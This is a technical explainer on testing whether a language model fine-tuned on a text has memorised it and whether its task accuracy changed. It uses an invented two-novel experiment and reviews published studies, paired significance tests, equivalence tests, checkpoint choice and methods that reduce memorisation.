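The first task, APEX, uses synthetic job applications. Each applicant has a dossier of emails, interview notes and forms, several hundred words long. The applicant's email address, phone number and postal address are scattered through it, along with the details of one to three other people. During training, the prompt contains the dossier, an instruction to extract the details, and the applicant's name and application number. The loss covers only the details the model has to fill in.

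When the dossier is in the prompt, the model can find every answer by reading it. For the closed-book test, the researchers remove the dossier and leave the instruction, name and number, so the model has to recall the phone number from its weights. It could not have learned that phone number in pretraining, because GPT-5.5 wrote the dossiers with placeholders, which a program then filled with made-up details unique to each applicant.

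The second task, MedCase, uses 14,489 published clinical cases and gives each patient an invented identifier, such as ZYRA-4927. The open-book and closed-book prompts both ask for the diagnosis of the patient with a given identifier, but only the open-book prompt describes the case. A model may already know some of the published cases, but only fine-tuning could have taught it which identifier goes with which diagnosis. Some diagnoses are easier to guess than others, so the researchers compare scores on training diagnoses with scores on 897 held-out ones. Open-book accuracy on unseen cases shows separately whether the model has learned to diagnose.

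Their third collection, of student essays, has no closed-book version because the models trained on the essays as running text, which includes the personal details. A student's name might appear at the top of an essay and again at the end, where the model could copy it. So when the researchers score a repeated detail, they start the context just after its previous occurrence. The repeated verse in novel A needs to be scored the same way.

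This rule leaves related clues in place. An email address often contains its owner's name, so the name appearing earlier in an essay could help a model predict the address. The same clue would help the reference model, so Target Reference Advantage, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, should cancel most of the effect. The rule can also leave very little context when a detail is repeated after a line or two, which makes recall harder to detect.

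For a novel, the tester can ask "Who bought the keeper's boat?" once with the chapter in the prompt and once without it. If model A can answer without the chapter and model B can't, model A has retained the fact, though not necessarily the book's wording.

### Fine-tuning compared with putting the text in the prompt

A model often makes better use of a text in its prompt than of the same text in its fine-tuning data. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 short items of invented news and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered accurately when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly when they had been fine-tuned on the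 news and it was not in the prompt, even at the best checkpoint from each run.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found an even larger gap with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one that names Daphne Barrington and then describes her as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

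Guessing among the four names would have scored about 25%, so a score near zero means that fine-tuning had pushed the model towards the wrong names. In the training data, the correct names had always come before their descriptions, and the model always chose names it had been trained to produce after a description. It may have stored the sentences but been unable to use them in reverse. Similarly, model A might complete "sold the boat to a man named" with "Orrin" but fail to answer "What did Orrin buy?" A closed-book test should therefore include questions that follow the order of the original sentence.

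The gap was smaller in Lampinen and colleagues' other tests. When the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, plain fine-tuning gave above-chance accuracy on reversed statements. For categories with only one fact in the training data, putting the text in the prompt helped very little. Both studies also found ways to improve fine-tuning. Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers with the news in the prompt, then fine-tuned the models on them. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to their open-book scores.

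A lower loss on a document does not show that a model can answer questions about it without the text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) updated models' weights on a document as the models processed it. The loss on the document fell by 5% to 20% in models with standard attention, but the models retrieved nothing from their updated weights on eight benchmarks of long-context use and knowledge.

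Having the text in the prompt during training can also prevent a model from storing it. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the training data, the models learned almost nothing that they could use without the item. The researchers call this contextual shadowing and attribute it to the answer already being easy to predict from the prompt, which left little loss to drive learning. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models did memorise applicants' details after training with the dossiers in the prompt, although mostly when training continued for longer than the task required. If the effect extends to books, a model trained on pairs of summaries and passages would store less of what it could already predict from the summaries.

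Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using text in its prompt. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, models went through a period of getting worse at answering questions with the news in the prompt while getting better at answering without it. Longer training often reversed the decline. If model A's open-book score on novel A falls after fine-tuning, a tester should therefore check several saved copies from different points in training before concluding that the model can no longer use a text in its prompt.

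## Testing whether task accuracy changed

Model A can recite 24 passages of novel A, and in a closed-book test it may be able to name the man who bought the keeper's boat. Neither result shows whether it has become better at reading other books. To find out, the tester needs questions whose answers aren't in novel A, and enough of them to distinguish a real change from chance.

### Choosing the test before training

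Before fine-tuning starts, the tester should write down the task, the questions, the prompt, the scoring rule and the smallest change that would matter. Otherwise, a tester who tries enough tasks, prompts or scoring rules can easily find an apparent improvement. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the tester tried twenty independent benchmarks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the tester would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent change.

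Three kinds of test are useful, and averaging their scores would hide what each one measures.

| Test | Example | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about novel A, without its text | Who bought the keeper's boat? | The model learned facts from the novel, or got better at guessing answers of this kind. |
| Questions about other books, with the passage in the prompt | Why does the narrator of this passage lie to her sister? | The model reads fiction more accurately. |
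| General benchmarks | Mathematics, coding, following instructions | The change extends beyond fiction. A lower score suggests that fine-tuning did damage. |

A model can sometimes answer a reading-comprehension question without reading the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the passages from RACE, a collection of exam questions, and the models kept 57% of their accuracy. They kept about half on QuALITY, even though its questions had already been filtered to keep those that need the passage. Guessing among the options explains only some of this accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the tester can give the model the questions several times without their passages and drop those it keeps getting right.

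### FictionalQA

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA to test models on facts they could not have known before training. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and expand each into an outline of people, places, dates and causes. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each outline in five styles: news reports, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. Finally, it wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all.

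GPT-4o also tried to answer every question twice, once with only the question and once with the document in the prompt. The researchers kept the questions it got wrong without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036 questions. The answers it gave with the document show whether a question can be answered from that document, but the researchers did not use them to filter the questions. They gave each question four answer options and counted a model as correct if it assigned the highest probability to the right option.

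The fine-tuning text for the Llama and Gemma base models included the documents but none of the questions. Only 5% of it was fictional, and the rest was ordinary web text. One small Llama model trained on the web text alone served as a control. Its accuracy stayed flat, so the gains in the other runs came from the fictional documents, not from further training in general.

The accuracy gains depended on the training material. They were largest when the documents covered every event in several styles. Holding out all the news reports or all the blog posts made little difference, but holding out a third of the events reduced the gains. Training on the outlines raised accuracy least, although the models' loss on those outlines fell almost to zero. The models clearly retained the outlines with little benefit to accuracy, but this doesn't show that the outline format was the cause. The training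 data contained only about 66 outlines, so the models trained on each one many more times than on each document. The researchers also never trained on one style alone, so their results don't show whether models learn facts better from news reports than from blog posts.

The most important result for a tester comes from the run with a third of the events held out. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

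| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events the model never trained on | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Almost all of the 13.4-point gain on questions about the training events also appeared on questions about events the model had never encountered, so most of it must have come from something the events share. A tester with only the questions about the training events would probably have credited the whole gain to learned facts.

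The answer options partly explain the improvement. A smaller model had chosen the wrong options from the answers to other questions, and one of them, "Western and Eastern", appeared in almost a third of the questions, including some that asked who had done something. Before training, Llama often ranked it first. Of the answers that changed from wrong to right, 26% for the training events and 30% for the unseen events had previously been "Western and Eastern". The model had learned what a plausible answer looks like, which requires no knowledge of the event. Other questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", which may be why accuracy levelled off at around 50%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also checked whether shared names and words could explain the gains on unseen events, and found no sign that they did.

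In the experiment with two novels, model B should therefore also answer the questions about novel A, to provide a baseline for gains that don't depend on that novel. The blind check also has to use the questions in their final format. GPT-4o failed all 3,036 questions when it had to write the answers, but the multiple-choice versions were easier, and Llama scored above the 25% expected from guessing before it was trained on any of the documents.

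FictionalQA provides limited evidence about fine-tuning a chat model on a book, for two reasons. First, when fictional text made up 50% or 100% of the training data, the researchers saw only verbatim memorisation, with no period in which the models also improved on unseen documents. Fine-tuning on a novel alone is closer to those runs than to the ones they report in detail. Second, they used base models to avoid the effects of instruction tuning, and tested them by ranking four options, which requires no writing. An instruction-tuned model usually has to write its answer, and fine-tuning can change how it does that.

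### Format, refusals and wording

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on short questions and answers about new facts in two subject areas. The models learned many of the facts. Their scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points, while their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points. The researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each option, so the models did not have to write anything.

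Much of the drop came from the form of the answers. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Their median response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%.

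These scores show a real loss for a user who wanted a letter as the answer, but they are poor evidence that the models had become worse at reasoning. The near-constant MMLU score doesn't rule that out, because MMLU covers different material. Scoring the same questions both ways would be a better test. A second set of runs provides stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues also trained these models to stay close to their original responses to general instructions. The average decline over all five benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts just as well, so learning the facts had not required the loss. A model fine-tuned on a novel as running text might drift the other way, towards long passages of prose, and the failure rate in these experiments was also high when responses became much longer.

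Measured accuracy can depend as much on the scoring program as on the model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's responses to a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Refusals cause a similar problem. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came last of four models on benchmarks where it often refused to answer, because refusals counted as errors. When the researchers scored only the questions it answered, it came first. That comparison may favour Fable 5 if it refused the harder questions, so it would be fairer to score all four models on the questions they all answered.

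Fine-tuning can change the refusal rate even when the training has nothing to do with the test. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sound warmer cut its refusals on 14,000 medical exam prompts from 633 to 50. The researchers excluded refusals from their scores. If they had counted them as errors, and the model had got 80% of the newly answered prompts right, its accuracy would have risen by 3.3 points with no gain in medical knowledge. Offering "Unknown" as an answer can lower accuracy. On true-or-false questions, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the share of questions on which a model abstained.

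Small changes to the prompt can also change scores by more than most fine-tuning would. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates worked examples in the prompt. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put the same questions into several prompt templates and measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 22 for Mistral-7B. The share of Phi-4's responses that the scoring program could read varied by 97 points, so most of its gap probably came from how its responses were formatted. Yet standard benchmarks report accuracy on a single phrasing, as *The Wording Effect* (2026) points out.

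If fine-tuning improves a model's responses to just one prompt template, a test that uses only that template will show a gain that disappears with another. To guard against this, the tester can write three or four versions of the prompt before training and give all of them to every model. Reporting the number of right answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable responses for each version also helps. A change in the number of refusals or unreadable responses is a change in behaviour, and the tester should read a sample of them before calling it a change in ability.

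### Comparing two models on the same questions

In the invented experiment, the tester gives models A and B 500 reading-comprehension questions. Each question is about a passage from a different book, and the prompt includes the passage. Neither model trained on any of these books. Both models answer every question in a readable form. Model A gets 315 right (63%) and model B gets 310 (62%).

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
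|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 270 | 45 |
| **Model A wrong** | 40 | 145 |

The 415 questions on which the models agree can't be used to tell which model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements. Model A is right on 45 of the 85 questions where the models disagree. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time, so the result is no evidence of a difference.

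A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large a difference the data still allow. With w wins and l losses on n questions, the difference in accuracy is (w − l)/n and its standard error is

SE = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n

The difference is 5/500, or 1.0 point, and the standard error is 1.84 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −2.6 to +4.6 points. If the tester repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference between the two models.

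Pairing the answers makes this interval much narrower. If the tester had only the two totals and treated them as independent, the interval would run from −5.0 to +7.0. Pairing needs no new data, only a record of which questions each model got right (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only published totals can therefore use the single-model figure as a rough estimate. For model B that would be 2.2 points, not far from the 1.84 calculated here.

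The wins and losses are also worth reporting because two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Singh found this in 128 of 145 published comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original.

On FictionalQA, the gain on events in the training documents was about half a point larger than the gain on unseen events, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −2.9 to +3.9 points. The data therefore don't establish that this model learned any facts specific to the events it trained on, although it could have learned a modest amount.

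That interval is probably too narrow, because many of the questions are about the same event. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. For a single model's score, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a benchmark with about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on a part of RACE with about three. If the 500 questions came from 50 passages and clustering doubled the standard error, the interval for model A's gain would run from −6.2 to +8.2.

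Small tests need different methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the normal distribution, like the ones above, understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

Some of the 85 disagreements may not come from training on the novels. A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors can change answers even when the program always picks the most probable token. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 questions, averaging reduced the smallest difference that would count as significant from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 questions, so the benefit shrinks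 after the first few repeats. Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero as an alternative to repeated runs, unless people will use the model that way, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between questions larger.

### Variation between training runs

So far the calculation compares one copy of model A with one copy of model B. The tester wants to know whether training on the two novels has different effects, but accuracy, like retention, varies between training runs.

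Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured this variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, while fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek. They trained the same configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences between training recipes that they had been trying to explain. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the variation was again in format.

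Other set-ups are much more stable. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.25 points over six runs of one small model, compared with 4.4 points in the Greek experiment. Fixing the seed doesn't remove run-to-run variation. In *AQLoRA*, three runs with the same seed varied as much as six with different seeds, because the training software was not fully deterministic.

Suppose the tester comparing models A and B wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of the choice of novel. If scores varied between runs as much as they did in the Greek experiment, the tester would need about 76 runs on each novel, even with unlimited questions. If the standard deviation were 0.25, one run on each would be enough. The tester already needs repeated runs to measure retention, and these will give a rough idea of which case applies.

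### The smallest detectable change

The tester should work out how small a change the test could detect before running it. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. If d is the share of questions on which the two models disagree, the standard error is close to √(d/n), and the smallest detectable difference is

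δ = 2.80 × √(d/n)

In the experiment d is 85/500, or 0.17, so 500 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 5.2 points. Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed for a smaller difference:

n = 2.80² × d/δ²

This comes to about 3,300 questions for 2 points and about 13,300 for 1 point. The tester won't know d in advance but can estimate it from a pilot test or from two earlier models.

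Because only disagreements count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, such as those every model gets right. This saves time without much loss of sensitivity. However, the difference in accuracy will be larger on the remaining questions than on the full set, so the tester can't report it as the difference for the full set.

### Testing for equivalence

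Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. With only ten questions, a test would almost always miss a difference of a few percentage points. To support a claim of equivalence, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and found that none was based on a margin stated beforehand.

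The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the true difference is above the lower margin and the other whether it is below the upper margin, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. For models A and B, that interval runs from about −2.0 to +4.0 points. With a margin of 2 points either way, TOST fails because differences of 3 or 4 points remain plausible. It would pass with a margin of 5 points, but that result is valid only if the tester chose the margin before seeing the results.

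Showing that two models' accuracies are within 2 points of each other takes even more questions than detecting a 2-point difference. At this rate of disagreement, equally accurate models need about 3,600 questions to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. Singh's formula gives about 2,600 for the same chance, but it accounts for the interval crossing only one margin, and the interval has to fit inside both. With 2,600 questions, equally accurate models would pass only about 60% of the time.

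### What "no measurable change" means

A tester who reports "no measurable change" for model A should also give the interval. On these 500 questions, with this prompt and scoring rule, model A scored 1.0 point higher than model B, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.6. A gain of 10 points is very unlikely, but the data can't distinguish a gain of 2 points from no gain, so a developer who would find a 2-point gain worthwhile doesn't yet know whether there was one.

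The comparison also can't detect an effect that both novels had. If training on any novel made the original model 3 points better at reading fiction, or 3 points worse, the difference between models A and B would still be close to zero. To measure such an effect, the tester has to give the original model the same 500 questions and count its wins and losses against each of the other two.

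## How retention and accuracy move separately during training

So far the tester has examined only the final copies of models A and B. Copies saved partway through training, called checkpoints, can show whether accuracy was still rising while the model memorised the book or had levelled off earlier. Suppose each model went through its novel eight times and the tester saved checkpoints of both.

| Passes (invented figures) | Model A's gain over model B on novel A | Extractable passages of novel A | Model A's loss on novel B | Reading questions model A gets right |
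|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 of 400 | 2.43 | 312 of 500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 of 400 | 2.36 | 316 of 500 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 8 of 400 | 2.37 | 314 of 500 |
| 8 | 1.70 | 24 of 400 | 2.40 | 315 of 500 |

The last row repeats the results of the earlier tests. Model A's loss on novel B, which it never trained on, is lowest after the second pass. Stopping there would have left one extractable passage and about the same reading score as after all eight passes. The other six passes added 23 extractable passages but no visible gain in accuracy, although a test of 500 questions could miss a change of a few points. Model A was already 0.50 ahead of model B after the second pass, so it had begun to retain the novel it trained on before its loss on novel B stopped improving.

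### What to plot

The simplest display is three stacked graphs that plot retention, held-out loss, and task accuracy with its confidence interval against the number of training passes.

Developers can't judge a model's accuracy from held-out loss alone. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a model trained for 20 passes through its data at a low learning rate. Its perplexity on the test answers rose to 16, meaning it gave the reference answers fairly low probability, but it still answered more than 70% of the test questions correctly.

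Measuring retention requires two curves, one for log-probability and one for extraction, because log-probability responds sooner. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. The loss on sequences that the model eventually memorised diverged from the loss on control sequences in less than 1% of the training run. Exact 32-token extraction came later than the memorisation of individual tokens.

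The order of the training text also affects the curves. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models progressively forget earlier data unless they train on it again. A checkpoint saved halfway through a pass may therefore show better retention of the most recent chapters than of earlier ones. Saving checkpoints at the end of each pass and shuffling the text between passes reduces this problem.

### Memorisation before the best checkpoint

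Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tracked memorisation while fine-tuning eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. Each run made up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. They trained on the same datasets both with task instructions and as plain text. An example counted as memorised if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, produced the next 20 exactly under greedy decoding.

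With either kind of training, memorisation in Pythia models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters was already high before the models reached their best held-out perplexity or their best task accuracy. This result appears only as a graph of the number of newly memorised examples at each pass, without a figure for the share of examples the models had memorised by then.

Stopping training at the best held-out perplexity led to more memorisation than stopping at the best accuracy, particularly when training with instructions. Slack and Al Moubayed suggest that accuracy depends more on what the model could do before fine-tuning, so it peaks with less memorisation.

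They also tested an early-warning score, the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true continuation that also appear in the model's output, in any order. Examples that a model was about to memorise usually scored well above those it never memorised. Stopping training when the average score passed 20 out of 100 more than halved memorisation. The table gives averages over six of the models, calculated from Slack and Al Moubayed's results.

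| Method | Examples memorised | Shortfall from the best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping at a warning score of 20 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Leaving some tokens out of the loss (Goldfish loss) | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Penalising sequences that become much more probable | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The 7.8% shortfall suggests that the models were still improving at their tasks when the warning score triggered early stopping. Memorisation had started early but overlapped with useful learning, so no stopping point avoided memorisation without losing some of that learning. The penalty did better on both measures, which suggests that penalising memorisation during training can separate it from useful learning more effectively than early stopping can.

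The percentages are hard to apply to a novel. Slack and Al Moubayed give no comparable rate for unseen text, and a model may complete some of the 20-token targets because they are predictable. Memorisation was highest for repetitive material, such as medical text and lists of names, and lower for news and reviews.

### What increases memorisation

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied one training condition at a time, mostly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the job applications, clinical cases and student essays from their open-book and closed-book tests, and scored only the sensitive details.

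Longer training greatly increased memorisation. Across 35 configurations of the job-application task, the average Target Reference Advantage on the secret details was 0.84 at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out text, used to decide when to stop) and 4.03 after a longer run. It rose in 33 of the 35 configurations. Across the datasets tested, memorisation generally kept rising until training had run for about ten times as many passes as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, then levelled off.

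The timing of memorisation depended on what else the model had to learn. When the model trained only on contact details in the job-application task, memorisation stayed flat until the validation minimum. On the essays, it rose from the start because the models could keep improving at ordinary prose while they memorised names and phone numbers. A novel is more like the essays because most of its text is ordinary prose, but its names and dates are hard to predict.

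Models also memorised more when they couldn't learn the rule behind an answer. In one task, a program calculated each applicant's portal number from six details in the dossier. The easiest of five rules used a small lookup table, and the hardest took the last four digits of a weighted sum of the details. The models learned only the easiest rule, with 30% to 100% accuracy on unseen applicants. They reproduced exact portal numbers without the dossier only for rules they had not learned. For one of these rules, they did so for 15% to 20% of the training applicants after long training.

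Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured accuracy and memorisation at 70 checkpoints from this task. They rescaled the AUC of each memorisation test so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect separation of training details from unseen ones. No checkpoint scored above one half on both accuracy and memorisation. In this task memorisation replaced learning the rule, so a model could greatly reduce its training loss and still be useless on new applicants.

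Small datasets had a similar effect to long training, and one novel is a very small dataset by the standard of these experiments. After the longer runs on 20 applicants, models gave the secrets of training applicants about 5,500 times the probability they gave those of unseen applicants. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7. Models trained on less data didn't generally need more passes to reach their validation minimum, so extra repetition doesn't explain most of the difference.

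A higher learning rate increased memorisation in 14 of 15 series of runs, even though each run stopped at its own validation minimum. The effect also appeared when the researchers compared runs with the same training loss, and they could not explain it. In a related test on the clinical cases, they updated the model after every example instead of averaging over 16. One pass then produced as much memorisation as 70 passes of the usual training at the same learning rate.

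Early stopping worked worst for rare items. The researchers mixed 20 questions about applicants' favourite numbers, which were random and appeared nowhere in the dossiers, into 2,000 ordinary examples. When the models were trained on the 20 questions alone, validation loss was lowest after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept validation loss falling for about ten passes, and each pass repeated the random numbers. For the smallest model, this made the probability ratio for those numbers about 66 times as high as training on the 20 questions alone. This figure is rough, since three runs with different seeds gave ratios from 99 to 8,671. In similar mixtures of clinical cases and job applications, the effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the ordinary examples in one or two passes.

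Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the validation minimum. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when every size used the same learning rate and the least when its rate was lower, so an apparent effect of size can easily be an effect of learning rate.

### Differences between tasks

Earlier work found that how much a model memorises depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of one 220-million-parameter model on five tasks, prompted them with the openings of training inputs, and ran plagiarism-detection software on the output. The share of outputs that matched training text rose from 14.0% to 22.3% after training on summarisation, from 1.6% to 8.3% for medical dialogue, and only from 0.08% to 0.15% for reading comprehension. A model trained to summarise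 clothing reviews also memorised more than one trained to classify the same reviews as positive or negative.

Zeng and colleagues argue that writing a summary requires more of the input than choosing a label does, so the model has to encode more of it. But a model trained to label a review "positive" may write too little to reveal what it has stored, and its training loss covers only the label, not the review. Slack and Al Moubayed computed the loss on the whole text, and their unprotected models memorised between 10% and 21% of question-answering examples. The two studies count memorisation differently, but the contrast suggests that memorisation depends heavily on which tokens the loss covers.

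### Reducing reproduction without losing accuracy

If retention and accuracy are separate, training should be able to reduce one without the other. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tried to reduce retention of text that models had memorised in pretraining. They searched a million web documents for passages that a model could continue, took the 16,000 best matches and had another model paraphrase them. They then trained the original model to prefer each paraphrase to the memorised wording.

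The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. A book passage counts as reproduced if the model's continuation scores above 0.5 on a measure of how much wording it shares, in the same order, with the real continuation. The comparison method, unlearning, trains the model directly against chosen texts, here the book passages in the test.

| | Book passages reproduced | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Famous texts recalled |
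|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 26.5% |
| After ParaPO | 1.6% | 61.2 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 1.5% |
| After unlearning | 0.0% | 64.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 17.0% |

ParaPO cut book reproduction by nine-tenths and lowered the three benchmark scores by 2.8 to 4.5 points. Some of that decline may be noise. The mathematics scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems, and a 4.5-point drop on a test that small could easily be chance. Unlearning removed the book passages and barely changed the benchmark scores, but reproduction of web text fell only from 33.4% to 28.3%, compared with 21.6% after ParaPO.

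The models in these results may still have stored the text. Chen and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model to respond to a setting that allowed or discouraged copying. With copying discouraged, its reproduction of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. With copying allowed, it recalled 27.5% of the famous texts, almost the same as the 28.0% before this training. The same weights produced both results, so the training had mostly changed when the model recited. This is evidence that recitation and accuracy can change separately, but the stored text might still have been contributing to the benchmark scores. Those benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether memorising books helps a model read fiction.

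Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' penalty acts earlier, while the model is still learning the text. They train the reference model first, then train the target on the loss

−log p_target(xₜ) + w · max(0, TRAₜ − ε)

for each token, where w is the strength of the penalty and ε is a threshold, usually zero. A token that both models find equally probable incurs no penalty, so the target can still learn whatever the reference's half of the data also teaches. Once the target pulls ahead of the reference on a token, a weight of 1 cancels the training signal for that token, and a larger weight reverses it.

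Without a penalty, the 160-million-parameter model memorised the 20 random numbers in its training mixture almost perfectly. A penalty of weight 2 reduced the highest of four memorisation scores to 0.08, about the level of an untrained model, and raised the held-out loss only from 0.012 to 0.015. A penalty of the same weight worked less well on the clinical cases, where a 1-billion-parameter model still had a memorisation score of 0.38 and its loss on unseen diagnoses rose from 2.28 to 2.64.

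This is better evidence than ParaPO that a model can learn a task without retaining its examples, because the penalty discourages the model from storing them in the first place. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured usefulness by held-out loss, not accuracy, and warn that loss alone doesn't establish that a model still produces useful diagnoses. A penalty that is too strong also reveals which details were in the training data, because the model starts to assign them lower probability than unseen ones.

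How independently retention and accuracy can change depends on the task. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) suppressed recitation by removing weight directions that the researchers associated with memorised text. Accuracy on open-book questions and non-numerical reasoning largely held and sometimes improved, but accuracy on arithmetic and closed-book facts fell much more. Answering from memory probably depends on some of the same weights as recitation, whereas a model answering from a passage in its prompt may not need its stored text.

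### Which checkpoints to test

A tester who can't afford to run every test on every checkpoint should cover at least these four:

- the model before fine-tuning
- the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss
- the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy
- the copy that people will use

The checkpoint with the highest accuracy needs a final score on new questions. If the tester picks the best of eight checkpoints and reports the score used to pick it, part of that score will be luck.

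Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. In the 35 job-application configurations, models at that point still gave training applicants' secrets an average of 2.6 times the probability they gave unseen ones. Longer training raised this to 112 times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also recommend pooling as much data as possible and using the lowest learning rate that reaches the required task performance. None of these measures brought memorisation of the sensitive details down to chance.

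Held-out loss is an average over thousands of tokens, most of them ordinary prose, so it can keep improving while model A memorises details such as Orrin buying the boat. To test whether a checkpoint has retained such details, the tester has to score the names, dates and addresses separately, then compare those scores with the scores for decoys and with model B's scores at the same point in training.

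## Why a model can retain passages without answering better

Model A can recite 24 passages of novel A, but a test of 500 questions found no sign that it answers questions about other books more accurately than model B. If a much larger test also found no gain, there could be several reasons. The task may not require anything in the novel. The model may have stored the text in a form that a question can't retrieve, or it may have been able to answer the questions before training. Training on a single book may have done damage that cancels out a gain. Or the model may give correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. Each explanation has a different remedy, and several can be true at once.

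### The task does not use the book

The 500 questions are about passages from other books, so being able to recite all of novel A would give a model no extra information about why the narrator of another novel lies to her sister. The training might still have made the model better at understanding fiction, but the original model had presumably already trained on many novels, and one more is a small addition to that data.

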